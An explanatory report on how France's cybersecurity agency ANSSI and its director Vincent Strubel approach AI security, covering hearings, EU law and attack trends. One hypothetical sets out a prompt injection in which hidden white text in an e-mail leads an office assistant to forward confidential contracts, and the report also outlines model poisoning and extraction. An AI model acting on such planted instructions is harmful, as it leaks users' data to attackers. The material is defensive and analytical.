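# Vincent Strubel, head of France's cybersecurity agency, on artificial intelligence and security

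## Strubel's office and what it can do about AI

Vincent Strubel is a French engineer and civil servant who has directed ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, since January 2023. ANSSI (Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information) protects the networks of the French state and of the companies the country most depends on, and responds when attackers breach them. Strubel speaks about artificial intelligence as the agency's head. His influence depends a good deal on his office's powers, which are more limited than his title might suggest.

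Strubel has spent almost his whole career at the agency or in a closely related body. According to ANSSI's (2023) announcement of his appointment, he studied at the École polytechnique and Télécom ParisTech, and in 2005 joined the DCSSI, the government directorate that became ANSSI four years later, as a specialist in operating system security. He then ran a laboratory for hardware and software architectures, the scientific and technical division and, from 2014, the whole expertise department. In July 2020 he left to head a new body, the OSIIC, which operates the classified information systems that ministries share. On 4 January 2023 the Council of Ministers, on the Prime Minister's proposal, appointed him to succeed Guillaume Poupard, who had led ANSSI for nine years.

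So Strubel can talk about AI as an engineer, and he has figures that few other people in France have. At a defence committee hearing on 13 May 2026, he told deputies that ANSSI handled about 1,360 incidents a year in both 2024 and 2025, according to the official record (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026). He warned that selection bias affects the count, which includes only the cases the agency hears about. He is also a government official, so he has a policy to defend as well as a threat to describe.

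### From the Prime Minister down to ANSSI

France's Prime Minister has his own responsibilities for national defence and security. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) helps him carry them out (ANSSI, 2023). ANSSI is under the secretary general, a post Nicolas Roche held in late 2026. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) describes the agency as a service of the Prime Minister, dating from 2009.

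ANSSI does not belong to any one ministry, so its staff can work on the systems of all of them. But it lacks the independence of a regulator such as a data-protection authority. Strubel pointed out to the deputies that a Prime Minister who loses confidence in ANSSI's director can replace him.

The agency defends and advises, but does not attack or spy. Strubel said at the hearing that France has offensive cyber capabilities, but that they have been outside ANSSI since its creation. In Britain, by contrast, the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. Strubel argues that the French arrangement keeps roles clear and preserves trust. That trust is useful because ANSSI receives several hundred reports a year from people who have found flaws in someone's systems, and they would presumably hesitate to report a flaw to a service that might prefer to exploit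 it.

Patricia Lemoine, a deputy from the presidential party, asked whether France should revise its restrained doctrine on offence. Strubel declined to set offence against protection, but he doubted that retaliation could replace it. Attackers can rebuild their infrastructure more easily than a hospital or a sewage plant can repair the damage.

The separate services coordinate through a committee known as the C4 (Centre de coordination des crises cyber), which the SGDSN chairs. Its members are ANSSI, the foreign and domestic intelligence services (DGSE and DGSI), the armed forces' cyber command (Comcyber), the defence procurement agency (DGA) and the foreign ministry. They pool their expertise and test their analyses against one another. Strubel therefore has access to more than his own agency's casework when he describes what states or criminals are doing, though listeners cannot tell which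 parts of a statement rest on intelligence.

### Fifty audits a year

According to Strubel, ANSSI had about 660 staff in May 2026, fewer than some of its European counterparts. It can carry out about 50 security audits a year. France has about 300 "operators of vital importance", the organisations whose failure would endanger the country, and they and the ministries have thousands of information systems. If ANSSI audited only those operators, and only one system at each, it would take six years to cover them all.

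Responding to incidents takes up the same staff's time. The largest operation Strubel mentioned, a response to state espionage, took 2,500 person-days, or twenty people working full-time for six months.

ANSSI reserves its own auditors for the most sensitive and complex systems, such as nuclear power stations. Since 2014 it has also vetted private firms that carry out audits to its standards. The risk of prioritizing some systems over others became clear in April 2026, when intruders broke into a portal of ANTS, the agency that issues French identity documents. ANSSI had audited the ANTS database that holds biometric data, but the portal, which also held personal data, was a lower priority. Strubel told the deputies that nobody could give every system the same attention.

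ANSSI also cannot order an organisation to improve its security and fine it if it refuses. At the time of the hearing, it could refer a case to a judge for criminal penalties, but this was slow. Strubel looked to European law for a faster process. NIS 2, an EU directive, imposes cybersecurity duties on organisations in eighteen sectors. He expected it to put about 20,000 French entities under supervision, with an independent commission deciding on administrative penalties. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation, imposes security duties on the makers of digital products, and its first obligations took effect on 11 September 2026. Strubel gave the example of a small hydroelectric dam or wind turbine that its manufacturer ships with a default password. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets requirements according to the risk a system poses, including cybersecurity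 requirements for some systems and models.

A directive such as NIS 2 takes full effect only when each country writes it into national law, and France is very late. Sabine Thillaye, who chaired the May hearing, hoped that parliament would finish before the summer, but it did not. Loupia (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* on 15 October 2026 that the full Assembly had still not debated the bill, almost two years after the EU deadline. President Macron had devoted an entire defence council to AI the day before.

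When a deputy asked in May whether ANSSI needed further powers, Strubel said no, he wanted to use the existing and pending legal texts first. That is a modest request from the head of an agency under fire, but it leaves much of his programme dependent on parliament.

### Three questions about AI

ANSSI's web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* divides the subject into the security of AI systems, attackers' use of AI, and defenders' use of AI. Public discussion tends to mix the three, but Strubel's statements are easier to judge when they are kept separate, because his agency has very different means of acting on each.

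Securing AI systems is the most familiar part of ANSSI's work on AI, because these systems are software. Like other software, they have vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program or its settings that an attacker can exploit. ANSSI holds that ordinary security measures apply to AI, but that security doctrine must also adapt to weaknesses specific to AI. Many of these weaknesses concern large language models, which are AI models that have learned from huge quantities of text to write and analyse language and computer code. Such a model may treat a sentence hidden in a web page or an e-mail as an instruction and act on it, and no ordinary patch fixes this. As with other software, ANSSI can publish recommendations, test a few important systems and help the owner after a break-in.

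The agency worries about attackers using AI to automate attacks and to create threats that adapt to each victim and keep changing. It has no control over a criminal who runs a model on his own machine or rents one abroad under a false name, but it can make targets harder to break into, using the same audits, warnings and legal duties as before. This partly explains why Strubel so often returns to basic precautions when asked about threats, old or new.

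Defenders can use AI to make security tools more effective and to automate part of their work. ANSSI states its objective as AI that "might benefit cyber-defence more than it does cyber-attackers", but it does not claim that AI already favours defenders.

ANSSI shares the work of testing AI with INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, which the government launched on 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit. INESIA is a network of four public bodies and has no legal existence of its own. Its members are: ANSSI; Inria, the national computer science research institute; LNE, the national testing and metrology laboratory; and PEReN, a state team of data specialists who assist the regulators of digital platforms. The SGDSN, ANSSI's parent body, steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. ANSSI is the cybersecurity specialist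 among the members, while the others bring research, measurement and the analysis of algorithms.

The institute took almost two years to publish anything under its own name. The first publications came out on 7 December 2026. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, contrasted them with France's position far behind the United States and China in building models. A country without a leading model can still hope to have influence in evaluation.

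### The 2026 reform and the dispute about ANSSI

French ministries have long run their own computing, each in its own way. A directorate called DINUM was supposed to coordinate them. Its then director, Stéphanie Schaer, told an inquiry committee of the Assemblée nationale that it was the "control tower" of the state's digital affairs, responsible for drawing up the strategy and steering its execution. Le Monde Informatique's *Refonte au plus haut niveau de la DSI de l'Etat*, in June 2026, credited Schaer with real progress on shared open-source tools but noted DINUM's chronic inability to impose technical choices on ministries.

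On 30 April 2026, soon after the ANTS break-in, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a national authority for digital matters and AI. The following week, Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, told the Assemblée nationale that the state was taking back control and changing both its course and its method. Many people heard this as a judgment against ANSSI. Opening the hearing of 13 May, Thillaye said the new authority would impose security rules on every ministry, which is close to ANSSI's own purpose.

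Strubel spent a good part of the hearing contesting that reading. He said the reform concerned the management of computing and did not change cybersecurity, since ANSSI would still set the requirements and check that ministries met them. He argued that the state's weak points (missing two-factor authentication, poor tracking of digital identities, obsolete software) come from the number and variety of its applications. Plenty of people report flaws to ANSSI, but correcting them is harder because the state often lacks the necessary control over its systems. His model was the shared network that now links the ministries, which replaced scattered infrastructure and brought together the expertise needed to protect it.

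Thierry Sother, a Socialist deputy, then brought up a press article from that morning. He said it reported great tension between ANSSI and the Prime Minister, with unnamed sources complaining that the agency no longer fulfilled its missions, had become too administrative and seldom carried out checks. Strubel rejected this outright. He said there was no tension, and that if there had been, the state would quickly have resolved it by replacing the agency's director general, which to his knowledge was not on the agenda. He also defended his staff, who give up weekends and holidays to deal with incidents.

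Strubel's denial is weak evidence, because a director whom the Prime Minister can dismiss at will could hardly have confirmed the story in a public session. The anonymous complaints deserve no more trust, although the figure of 50 audits gives some support to the one about checks. Readers can compare his account of the reform with the text, which the government has since published.

A decree of 26 November 2026 supports Strubel's account of the division of labour. It turns DINUM into a new authority, Ariane (Autorité de référence de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique de l'État), from 1 January 2027. SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM* (2026), a commentary by a French IT consultancy that quotes the decree at length, explains that Ariane will draw up the state's technical doctrine for computing and AI, which will incorporate ANSSI's security requirements. Ariane's new power is over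 ministries, which will have to use the shared tools on a list that its director draws up. It will not regulate the AI industry, despite its name. A ministry can obtain a temporary exemption if a shared tool does not meet its requirements for security, confidentiality or availability. The list did not yet exist at the end of November.

The arrangement may suit ANSSI well on AI, since it gives the agency's advice a force that ANSSI could not give it alone. DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026), dated 3 December, is an early example. It governs the use of AI in writing software for the state, and DINUM prepared it with ANSSI's support on security. Seventeen of its twenty rules are mandatory. A human must approve every change to shared code. Programmers must treat code that an AI agent helped to produce as an outside contributor's, and must run the agent in isolation. Security must never rest solely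 on the instructions given to the AI, a rule that directly addresses the weakness of language models described above. The doctrine does not cover classified systems or cyberdefence operations.

ANSSI seems to have ended the year with more authority. After the hearing, Marchive (2026) reported in *Une véritable autorité de l’Anssi en cas de cyberattaque* that Lecornu had asked the agency to strengthen the response to attacks on ministries' systems, and that this would involve giving it greater authority. This suggests that the government has not given up on the agency.

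La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the government was creating new posts only a few at a time. Despite Lecornu's show of resolve, it reported, the government was struggling to reinforce state services after a year of spectacular intrusions.

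## 2023 to 2025: Forum InCyber, the Paris AI summit and the AI Act

On 6 April 2023, when Strubel had led ANSSI for three months, the defence committee was examining a military planning bill, and Jean-Marie Fiévet, a deputy from the presidential party, asked him about ChatGPT. Fiévet suggested that attackers with AI might soon bring a whole country to a halt, which would make AI a more powerful weapon than the atomic bomb. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2023), Strubel replied that the term "AI" dates from 1956 and that AI does not really change what attackers can do, though it may help them manipulate people and look for vulnerabilities. He said attackers had already paralysed countries without AI, and cited Albania, Costa Rica and Montenegro. He added that AI could also help to detect attacks.

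His examples show that attackers could already do serious damage without AI, but they are weak evidence of whether AI would make such attacks more frequent.

### AI enters his message slowly

The hearing fell in the same week as Forum InCyber, the large annual cybersecurity conference in Lille, whose 2023 theme was cloud computing. InCyber Forum's *InCloud we trust ?* (2023), a collection of highlights, quotes Strubel twice, but not on AI. He wanted cybersecurity to move from haute couture to ready-to-wear so that it could reach far more people, and he warned companies that they still had to look after their backups and updates when using the cloud.

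Forum InCyber's theme in 2024 was AI, and Strubel took part in a plenary session on reinventing cybersecurity for the age of AI. He may have said more about AI on stage, but the remark that the organisers chose for InCyber Forum's *Ready for AI ?* (2024) was about scaling up, meaning security products that suit the many organisations now under threat. Scale was his main subject in these years. He had stressed it that January in a talk at his old school, summarised in École Polytechnique's *Cybersecurity needs explode as cyberthreats grow* (2024). Policlinico Gemelli's *In Cyber Forum 2025* (2025) lists him again among the speakers for April 2025, when the theme was trust, according to OpenAgenda's *Forum INCYBER*. There is no sign that he made AI his subject there.

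Members of parliament brought up AI more often than Strubel did. On 5 March 2025 he testified under oath to an inquiry into the organisation of elections. He talked at length about voting machines and online voting, and AI came up only near the end, when the rapporteur, Antoine Léaument, imagined a fake video of a candidate endorsing an opponent. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission d’enquête concernant l’organisation des élections en France* (2025), Strubel answered that AI greatly simplifies tasks that used to require expertise but does not achieve the impossible. Skilled people could forge a video before AI, and now much less experienced people can do it too. For cyberattacks, he called AI a lever for both attackers and defenders, not a break with the past.

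Strubel spoke about AI at greater length before the foreign affairs committee on 7 May 2025, although most of that hearing concerned Russia. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who was preparing a report on AI in foreign interference, asked how states, criminals and activists were using it. Michel Guiniot, of the Rassemblement national, asked about malicious software that acts on its own. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), Strubel saw no change of paradigm and did not expect a "cyberarmageddon". He granted that AI would produce more convincing scam messages, but said badly written ones already fool people. It would also allow large-scale attacks, he said, but attackers had automated their work long before. He complained that debate about AI lumps cybersecurity together with ethics, reliability and *Terminator*-style machine revolts. When another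 deputy raised quantum computing, he said AI was a gradual evolution, whereas a quantum computer able to break today's encryption would change everything on the day it appeared.

Strubel's position barely changed in two years. It is a reasonable answer to deputies who imagine AI as a superweapon, but his own testimony on elections shows its weakness. If AI lets beginners do what once took an expert, it does change the capabilities of those beginners, and there are a great many of them. An agency as small as ANSSI has reason to worry about the number of competent attackers as well as what the best of them can do. He offered no figures on this in either hearing.

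### The risk analysis for the Paris summit

For the Paris AI summit of February 2025, ANSSI chose to concentrate on the security of AI systems themselves, which deputies had hardly asked about. On 7 February it presented *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025). Nineteen foreign partners co-signed the analysis, including the British, German and South Korean agencies, as did five French public bodies, including Inria and the data-protection authority, CNIL.

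The agency's main message was rather deflating. In a press release at the end of the summit, ANSSI's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), it stressed that the most credible attacks on AI systems are still the classic ones, such as hijacking an administrator's account or exploiting a flaw in an ordinary component. It then distinguished three kinds of attack that are specific to AI:

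- **Poisoning** corrupts the training data or the model. ANSSI's example is a warehouse whose video surveillance has learned to treat anyone in clothes of a certain colour as harmless, so that the alarm stays silent.
- **Extraction** recovers confidential information from a trained model, either the data it learned from or its internal settings. A spy might get a vaccine formula out of a drug company's system in this way.
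- **Evasion** leaves the model intact and manipulates what goes into it. A fraudster might adjust the details of a bank transfer until the fraud detector lets it through.

ANSSI considered all three less likely in the near future than ordinary attacks, and noted that the warehouse scenario would require extensive preparation. It gave no incident counts to support this ranking, so readers have to take it as expert judgement.

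Poisoning explains why the agency pays so much attention to the AI supply chain, meaning the data, models, software libraries and hosting that go into an AI system. An auditor can read the code that determines what a conventional program does, but a model's behaviour comes from training data that the organisation using it may never have seen. Anyone who tampers with that data also tampers with the model and every system that runs it. In its undated note *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle*, ANSSI therefore counts training as part of the finished system's supply chain.

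The analysis also recommends ways to address these risks. *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which co-signed the analysis, lists the main recommendations. It says organisations should match an AI system's autonomy to the importance of what it does, map its supply chain, track its connections to other systems, and monitor and maintain it continuously. It also says they should not use AI to automate critical actions. Most of this would be sound advice for any software, but the restriction on autonomy is the most clearly specific to AI.

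Strubel said in the press release that he wanted AI specialists and security specialists to work together on the risks and opportunities, "far from the merchants of fear and the merchants of dreams".

### An assistant that reads the company's e-mail

A company might download a free language model, set it up as an office assistant and connect it to the staff's e-mail and shared documents. The assistant would summarise messages, find files and draft replies.

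An attacker could publish a doctored version of the model and hope that the company picks it, which is poisoning. If the company has trained the model further on its own correspondence, he could question the assistant until it repeats something confidential, which is extraction. He could also send an e-mail with a hidden request, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to look for recent contracts and forward them to an outside address. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the assistant treats the hidden request as an instruction and forwards the contracts, without the attacker having stolen a password or broken into a server. This is closest to evasion, since the attacker has changed only the input.

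An attacker could also steal an employee's password and read the mail himself, which ANSSI considers likely. The AI assistant makes this old attack worse, because whoever controls the account can use it to search years of correspondence in seconds.

The recommendations apply quite directly here. Mapping the supply chain means knowing where the model came from and who would announce a flaw in it. Tracking connections means asking whether the assistant needs access to every mailbox and folder, or only to those of its user. Limiting autonomy means the assistant may draft an e-mail but a human must send it. These measures limit the damage when the model follows the hidden sentence. They don't stop it from doing so, which would be a less realistic aim.

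ANSSI also warns that finding the root cause is unusually hard when an AI system misbehaves, so after a suspected attack the company may not know for a long time whether it can trust the assistant again. The agency advises designing the surrounding systems so that they can work without the AI component for a prolonged period.

### The crisis exercise at the Campus Cyber

On 11 February 2025, ANSSI tested this kind of situation with AI and security specialists who would have to deal with it, at the Campus Cyber, a shared centre for the French cybersecurity industry near Paris. Strubel later told deputies that 250 experts took part. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), an account of the lessons published that September, lists 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, from more than 70 companies, plus 50 facilitators and observers.

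It was a tabletop exercise, so nobody attacked a real system. Participants sat in mixed crisis rooms, each with two facilitators, one expert in crisis management and one in AI security. They received each scenario in stages and discussed how they would respond. Both scenarios involved a compromised AI supply chain. In one, opportunistic attackers exploited a critical flaw in an open-source model for office work, and data leaked through an AI assistant much like the one described above. In the other, a state poisoned an airport's video-surveillance data, compromising a critical AI control system. The second scenario resembles the warehouse attack that ANSSI described as particularly complex, though a state might well have the patience to carry it out.

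Eleven questions guided the discussion, including what would alert an organisation that someone was exploiting a flaw in its AI, how to judge whether an AI supplier takes security seriously, how to reconstruct a past attack from old data, and how to isolate the system. Many of these are standard questions in any cyber crisis, but AI makes some of them much harder to answer.

Publishers can fix normal software with a patch, but retraining a large model is expensive, so the participants suggested temporarily swapping in another model or making targeted adjustments to the faulty one. They also wanted manual procedures to fall back on for critical processes. Several recommendations concerned the gap between security specialists and data scientists. For instance, public alerts about AI vulnerabilities should make sense to data scientists, who often run the models but may never have read a security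 bulletin. The participants agreed that suppliers must protect their customers, but that customers who choose an open-source model have a responsibility to examine it.

Another proposal was to record a model's written reasoning, so that investigators can later work out why it behaved strangely. Such a record could provide clues but not proof, because the reasoning a model writes down does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

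ANSSI points out that the recommendations commit neither the participants nor the organisers. The exercise did not measure how well anyone performed, so it cannot be used to judge how ready these companies were. Its more lasting product may be the kit that ANSSI published in English. The kit contains the scenario, the questions and a guide for players, and any organisation can use it to run the exercise itself.

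### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act turns part of this advice into law. Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or help to run critical infrastructure. Their providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout the system's life. The systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, a list that covers all three of ANSSI's categories.

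Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them; report serious incidents; and protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys or lifts. For now, the Act's security duties apply to a handful of large developers and almost none of the organisations that ANSSI usually deals with.

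ANSSI will not be the main enforcer of either article. The Commission supervises general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, the French government's September 2025 proposal divides the work among existing regulators, with technical support from ANSSI and PEReN. Standards may give the agency more influence. Under Article 40, a provider that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so the people who write those standards will largely decide what Article 15 means in practice. Participants in the Paris exercise called for security evaluations and certification based on common standards of this kind.

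Strubel does not seem to have made any traceable public statement about the AI Act. In May 2025 he praised the EU's recent legislation, naming NIS 2, the Cybersecurity Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. He thought the priority was now to apply the existing rules, and simplify them if necessary, more than to write new ones. In May 2026 he again presented NIS 2 and the Cyber Resilience Act as his tools and did not mention the AI Act. His agency, ANSSI, also wants new rules tailored to AI.

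The e-mail assistant is an example of why his preference makes sense. It would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to it even in 2028, but the other two laws could.

NIS 2 does not single out AI, but a company within its scope must manage the risks to all the systems it relies on, including suppliers' systems, and give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. An assistant that leaks contracts would fall under both duties. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that sells AI software in the EU will have to design it securely and fix its vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, but since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, also within 24 hours. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements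 can generally count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts free software published outside any commercial activity. This gap matters for the Paris scenario because some open-source models may fit that description.

The Senate voted on the French bill for NIS 2 on 12 March 2025. Strubel appeared before the Assemblée's special committee on the bill on 7 May, a few hours after his foreign affairs hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission spéciale*, 2025). The bill has stalled since then, so one of the two measures he prefers is still not in place in France, and the other is only partly in force.

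### Evaluating an AI product

All these rules depend on someone being able to check whether an AI product is secure. ANSSI has long experience of checking conventional products and services, and it publishes a catalogue of those it recommends. The usual method is harder to apply to AI. An evaluator can test a firewall against a fixed list of functions, but a language model accepts any sentence, and rephrasing a harmless request may turn it into an attack. The supplier may also retrain the model after the evaluation, which makes it unclear how much of the result still holds.

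It is not obvious what counts as a security failure. ANSSI separates cybersecurity, which presupposes an attacker, from "safety", which covers accidental errors such as invented answers. But its own examples show how easily accidental errors can help attackers. A programming assistant may accidentally write vulnerable code that an attacker later exploits, or an AI tool may write firewall rules that are too lax and let an intruder in. An evaluator would miss both problems by ignoring accidental errors, but could never finish testing for every possible one.

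In August 2026, eighteen months after the Paris summit, ANSSI called for an outside review of its method for evaluating AI products. The agency had already been advising people to secure such systems.

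## Spring 2026: AI speeds up attacks without changing their nature

While advising organisations on how to secure their AI, ANSSI also tracked how attackers used the technology. On 4 February 2026, CERT-FR, the agency's incident response and alert team, summarised the evidence in ANSSI's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026). At that date, the agency knew of no attack on a French target that had used AI, and it had not identified any AI system able to carry out every step of an attack alone.

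The claim about French targets is slightly at odds with the agency's own casework. ANSSI's annual threat overview, *Panorama de la cybermenace 2025*, reports that the agency had repeatedly found websites that seemed to be AI-generated while investigating private companies that sell hacking tools. The sites hosted malicious files or collected technical details about visitors to pick out targets. Stray text in the middle of paragraphs suggested that AI had generated them. Presumably the agency had not linked the sites to an attack on a particular French victim.

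### What AI could do in February

Attackers choose a victim, break into their systems, run malicious code and use what they steal. AI already helped with most of these steps. Operators linked to Iran had reportedly used Google's Gemini to research experts and organisations, and North Korean ones had invented companies and employees on social networks. A malicious program called Promptflux uses Gemini to rewrite its entire code every hour so that security software will not recognise it. Ukraine's cyberdefence service said Russian operators used AI to find the valuable parts of stolen data. Security companies and foreign governments reported nearly all these cases, and ANSSI did not vouch for most of them.

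Finding new vulnerabilities was the exception. When researchers tested about fifty models, only three produced a working attack, and only after many hours. ANSSI considered most available models too unstable and limited to find, quickly or in quantity, "zero-days" (flaws that attackers use before the public knows of them or before a fix exists). It knew of no proven case of attackers using a zero-day that generative AI had discovered. But it mentioned XBOW, a system that scans thousands of web applications without human help and had reported hundreds of flaws by June 2025.

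ANSSI thought it plausible that the most capable groups would fully or almost fully automate an attack in the short or medium term. It also warned that defenders can hardly judge attackers' progress from the attacks that reach their targets. A flaw found by an AI looks much like one found by a person, so the lack of proven cases was never very reassuring. In the English summary of the annual overview, ANSSI wrote that attackers' interest in AI tools did "not yet signify a complete paradigm shift".

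### What changed in April

In early April the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and turning them into attacks. Instead of putting it on sale, Anthropic reserved access for at least three months for a group of partners called Glasswing, so that they could test their own defences first. The group initially consisted of eleven American companies and organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Campus Cyber, the industry centre that hosted ANSSI's crisis exercise, describes the arrangement in *Mythos et autres modèles-frontière* (2026).

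The British AI Security Institute had access to the model and confirmed a significant improvement. Mozilla released fixes for flaws in its Firefox browser that AI had helped to find. One of the partners, an American security company, said Mythos did a year's worth of human penetration testing in three weeks, though partners have an interest in saying so.

ANSSI's February assessment of the models available at the time was still true, since attackers could not buy Mythos. But AI was suddenly advancing fastest in the search for new vulnerabilities, the step of an attack where ANSSI had found it weakest.

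### Strubel's answer on 13 May

Strubel appeared before the defence committee about five weeks later. According to the official minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel* (2026), neither he nor any deputy mentioned Mythos, and no deputy asked how attackers use AI, though Strubel raised that subject himself.

Strubel began with the present threat, which he called a "high plateau", not an explosion. ANSSI receives about ten reports a day and confirms about four as incidents. He gave two reasons to expect worse. The first was AI, which he described as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a total break. It makes vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit, so attacks become faster and more numerous. The second was the scenario behind France's national defence planning, in which hostile states, criminals and activists all attack at once.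 He expected a significant increase in incidents in the coming years.

Strubel had used almost the same phrase about a break in 2023 and 2025, but he had then played down AI's effect on the scale of attacks. Now he told deputies to prepare for a clear rise.

Strubel's agency had not yet recorded a surge in incidents. It counted 1,361 in 2024 and 1,366 in 2025, after 831 in 2022 and 1,112 in 2023 (ANSSI). Data thefts rose by half between 2024 and 2025, from 130 to 196, while all other incidents combined fell from 1,231 to 1,170. Strubel did not blame AI for the thefts. He said criminals were turning to data theft, sometimes in place of ransomware, because it is simpler to carry out, harder to counter and still profitable.

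Strubel said that 60% of the claimed thefts were bluff, but that ANSSI had to check every claim, and that disproving a false one took as much effort as analysing a real one. AI could plausibly make false claims easier to produce, which would exhaust defenders without increasing the number of real incidents.

The flat total does tell us something. If AI had caused a great surge of successful attacks on French public bodies and large companies by the end of 2025, ANSSI would probably have noticed. It can't rule out a smaller effect, for several reasons:

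- An "incident" in ANSSI's count is an attack that succeeded. If AI doubled the number of attempts and defenders stopped the additional ones, the total would stay the same.
- The Paris Olympics made 2024 an exceptional year. Matching it in a year without the Games may conceal an underlying rise.
- The selection bias that Strubel warned of matters here too, since public bodies report attacks more readily than others.
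- The series ends in December 2025, four months before Mythos.

When asked whether France was the most attacked country in the world, Strubel replied that nobody can count cyberattacks reliably. For the 2024 Olympics, ANSSI counted about 500 attacks and the International Olympic Committee counted 55 billion. The agency counted attacks that affected their target, whereas some other methods count every message an attacker sends.

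### Why a shared flaw is worse

Strubel also described AI itself as a weakness. Organisations are deploying it very quickly and on a large scale, he said, without the security guarantees they have for conventional software. If they all adopt the same few models, they risk creating a "monoculture", with flaws shared across the whole digital world that may only become critical later. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field is planted with the same variety.

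Suppose a hundred hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that lets attackers shut the hospital down. If the flaws are unrelated, an average of one hospital a year is shut down, and the chance of five or more in the same year is about 0.3%. If all the hospitals use the same system, with the same 1% chance, the average is still one a year, but typically nothing happens for decades and then all hundred close at once. When a single hospital closes, its neighbours can take its patients and ANSSI can send a team, but when all hundred close, no neighbour is open and ANSSI can't send a team to each one. The attacker also has to develop only one attack.

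Such uniformity would make one existing attack more effective. Language models sometimes invent the names of software packages when they write code. Attackers look for these names, publish malicious packages under them and wait for programmers to install them (ANSSI). The more programmers rely on the same model, the more of them are likely to receive the same invented name. ANSSI also cited British research suggesting that 250 malicious documents may be enough to poison a model, regardless of how much other data it is trained on. But ANSSI knew of no actual case of poisoning, and Strubel gave the deputies no example of a monoculture failing.

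Uniformity has advantages too. When a supplier runs a model on its own servers, it can correct a fault once for all its customers, and a popular model gets more scrutiny than an obscure one. Strubel made much the same argument elsewhere in the hearing when he called for ministries to share more of their computing. That call is compatible with concern about uniformity if sharing is limited to systems that the state understands and controls. It would then be a bad idea for most AI models for now, because nobody can yet check them properly. Strubel did not draw this distinction, but the state will need to as it puts shared AI tools into ministries.

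### Thirty per cent of what?

Answering a question from Emmanuel Fernandes, of the left-wing LFI, Strubel said the world could soon see 50,000 newly identified vulnerabilities in a year. According to the Assemblée nationale, he added that attackers exploit about 30% of them within 24 hours of publication. That would be about 15,000 a year, or 41 a day.

Later in the hearing Antoine Valentin, a deputy from the right-wing UDR group, quoted a very similar figure from ANSSI's overview, but as a share of the vulnerabilities *exploited* in 2025. He said attackers had used 29% of these on or before the day of publication, and nobody remarked on the discrepancy.

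Valentin had it right. ANSSI took the number from VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploitation. VulnCheck found 884 vulnerabilities in 2025 with first evidence of exploitation, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. Since VulnCheck can count only the exploitation that somebody has noticed, its total is a minimum. ANSSI also cites a broader estimate, that attackers ever exploit about 6% of all vulnerabilities. The results are far apart:

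| Reading | Calculation | Exploited by about the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Strubel's words in the minutes | 30% of 50,000 | 15,000 |
| The 6% estimate, then the 29% | 29% of 3,000 | 870 |
| VulnCheck's own count | 29% of 884 | 256 |

The figure in the minutes is about 17 times the middle one and nearly 60 times the lowest. It would also mean that attackers exploit five times as many vulnerabilities on the first day as they ever exploit under the 6% estimate. Most likely, Strubel or whoever prepared the minutes left out the word "exploited". The slip matters because an organisation that had to fear 41 new attacks a day would need a different strategy from one that had to fear one or two it could not identify in advance.

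VulnCheck measures time from when a flaw receives an official identifier, which sometimes happens after a public warning, so not all the flaws in its figure were secret when attackers used them. Its share rose from 24% to almost 30%. *L'IA fait changer d'échelle les menaces cyber* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund puts the share at a little over 50% for 2025 and above 70% for 2026, on partial data. The two sources evidently count differently, since they disagree about 2025, and comparing VulnCheck's 29% with the IMF's 70% would greatly exaggerate the rise. Both series rise, however, so the trend is clearer than the level. The IMF attributes the increase partly to AI, which fits Strubel's description of an acceleration.

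### Living with unpatched flaws

Strubel's number was faulty, but the conclusion he drew from it was sensible. He told the deputies that no one could correct every flaw instantly, and that organisations should build systems robust enough to tolerate vulnerabilities for a time.

Two cases from ANSSI's overview show what he means. In the summer of 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. ANSSI saw the first attacks at the end of June, but Microsoft released its fixes on 8 and 20 July, so customers had nothing to install for at least a week. Some attackers also stole the keys that protect sensitive data, so customers who installed the fix without changing their keys remained exposed.

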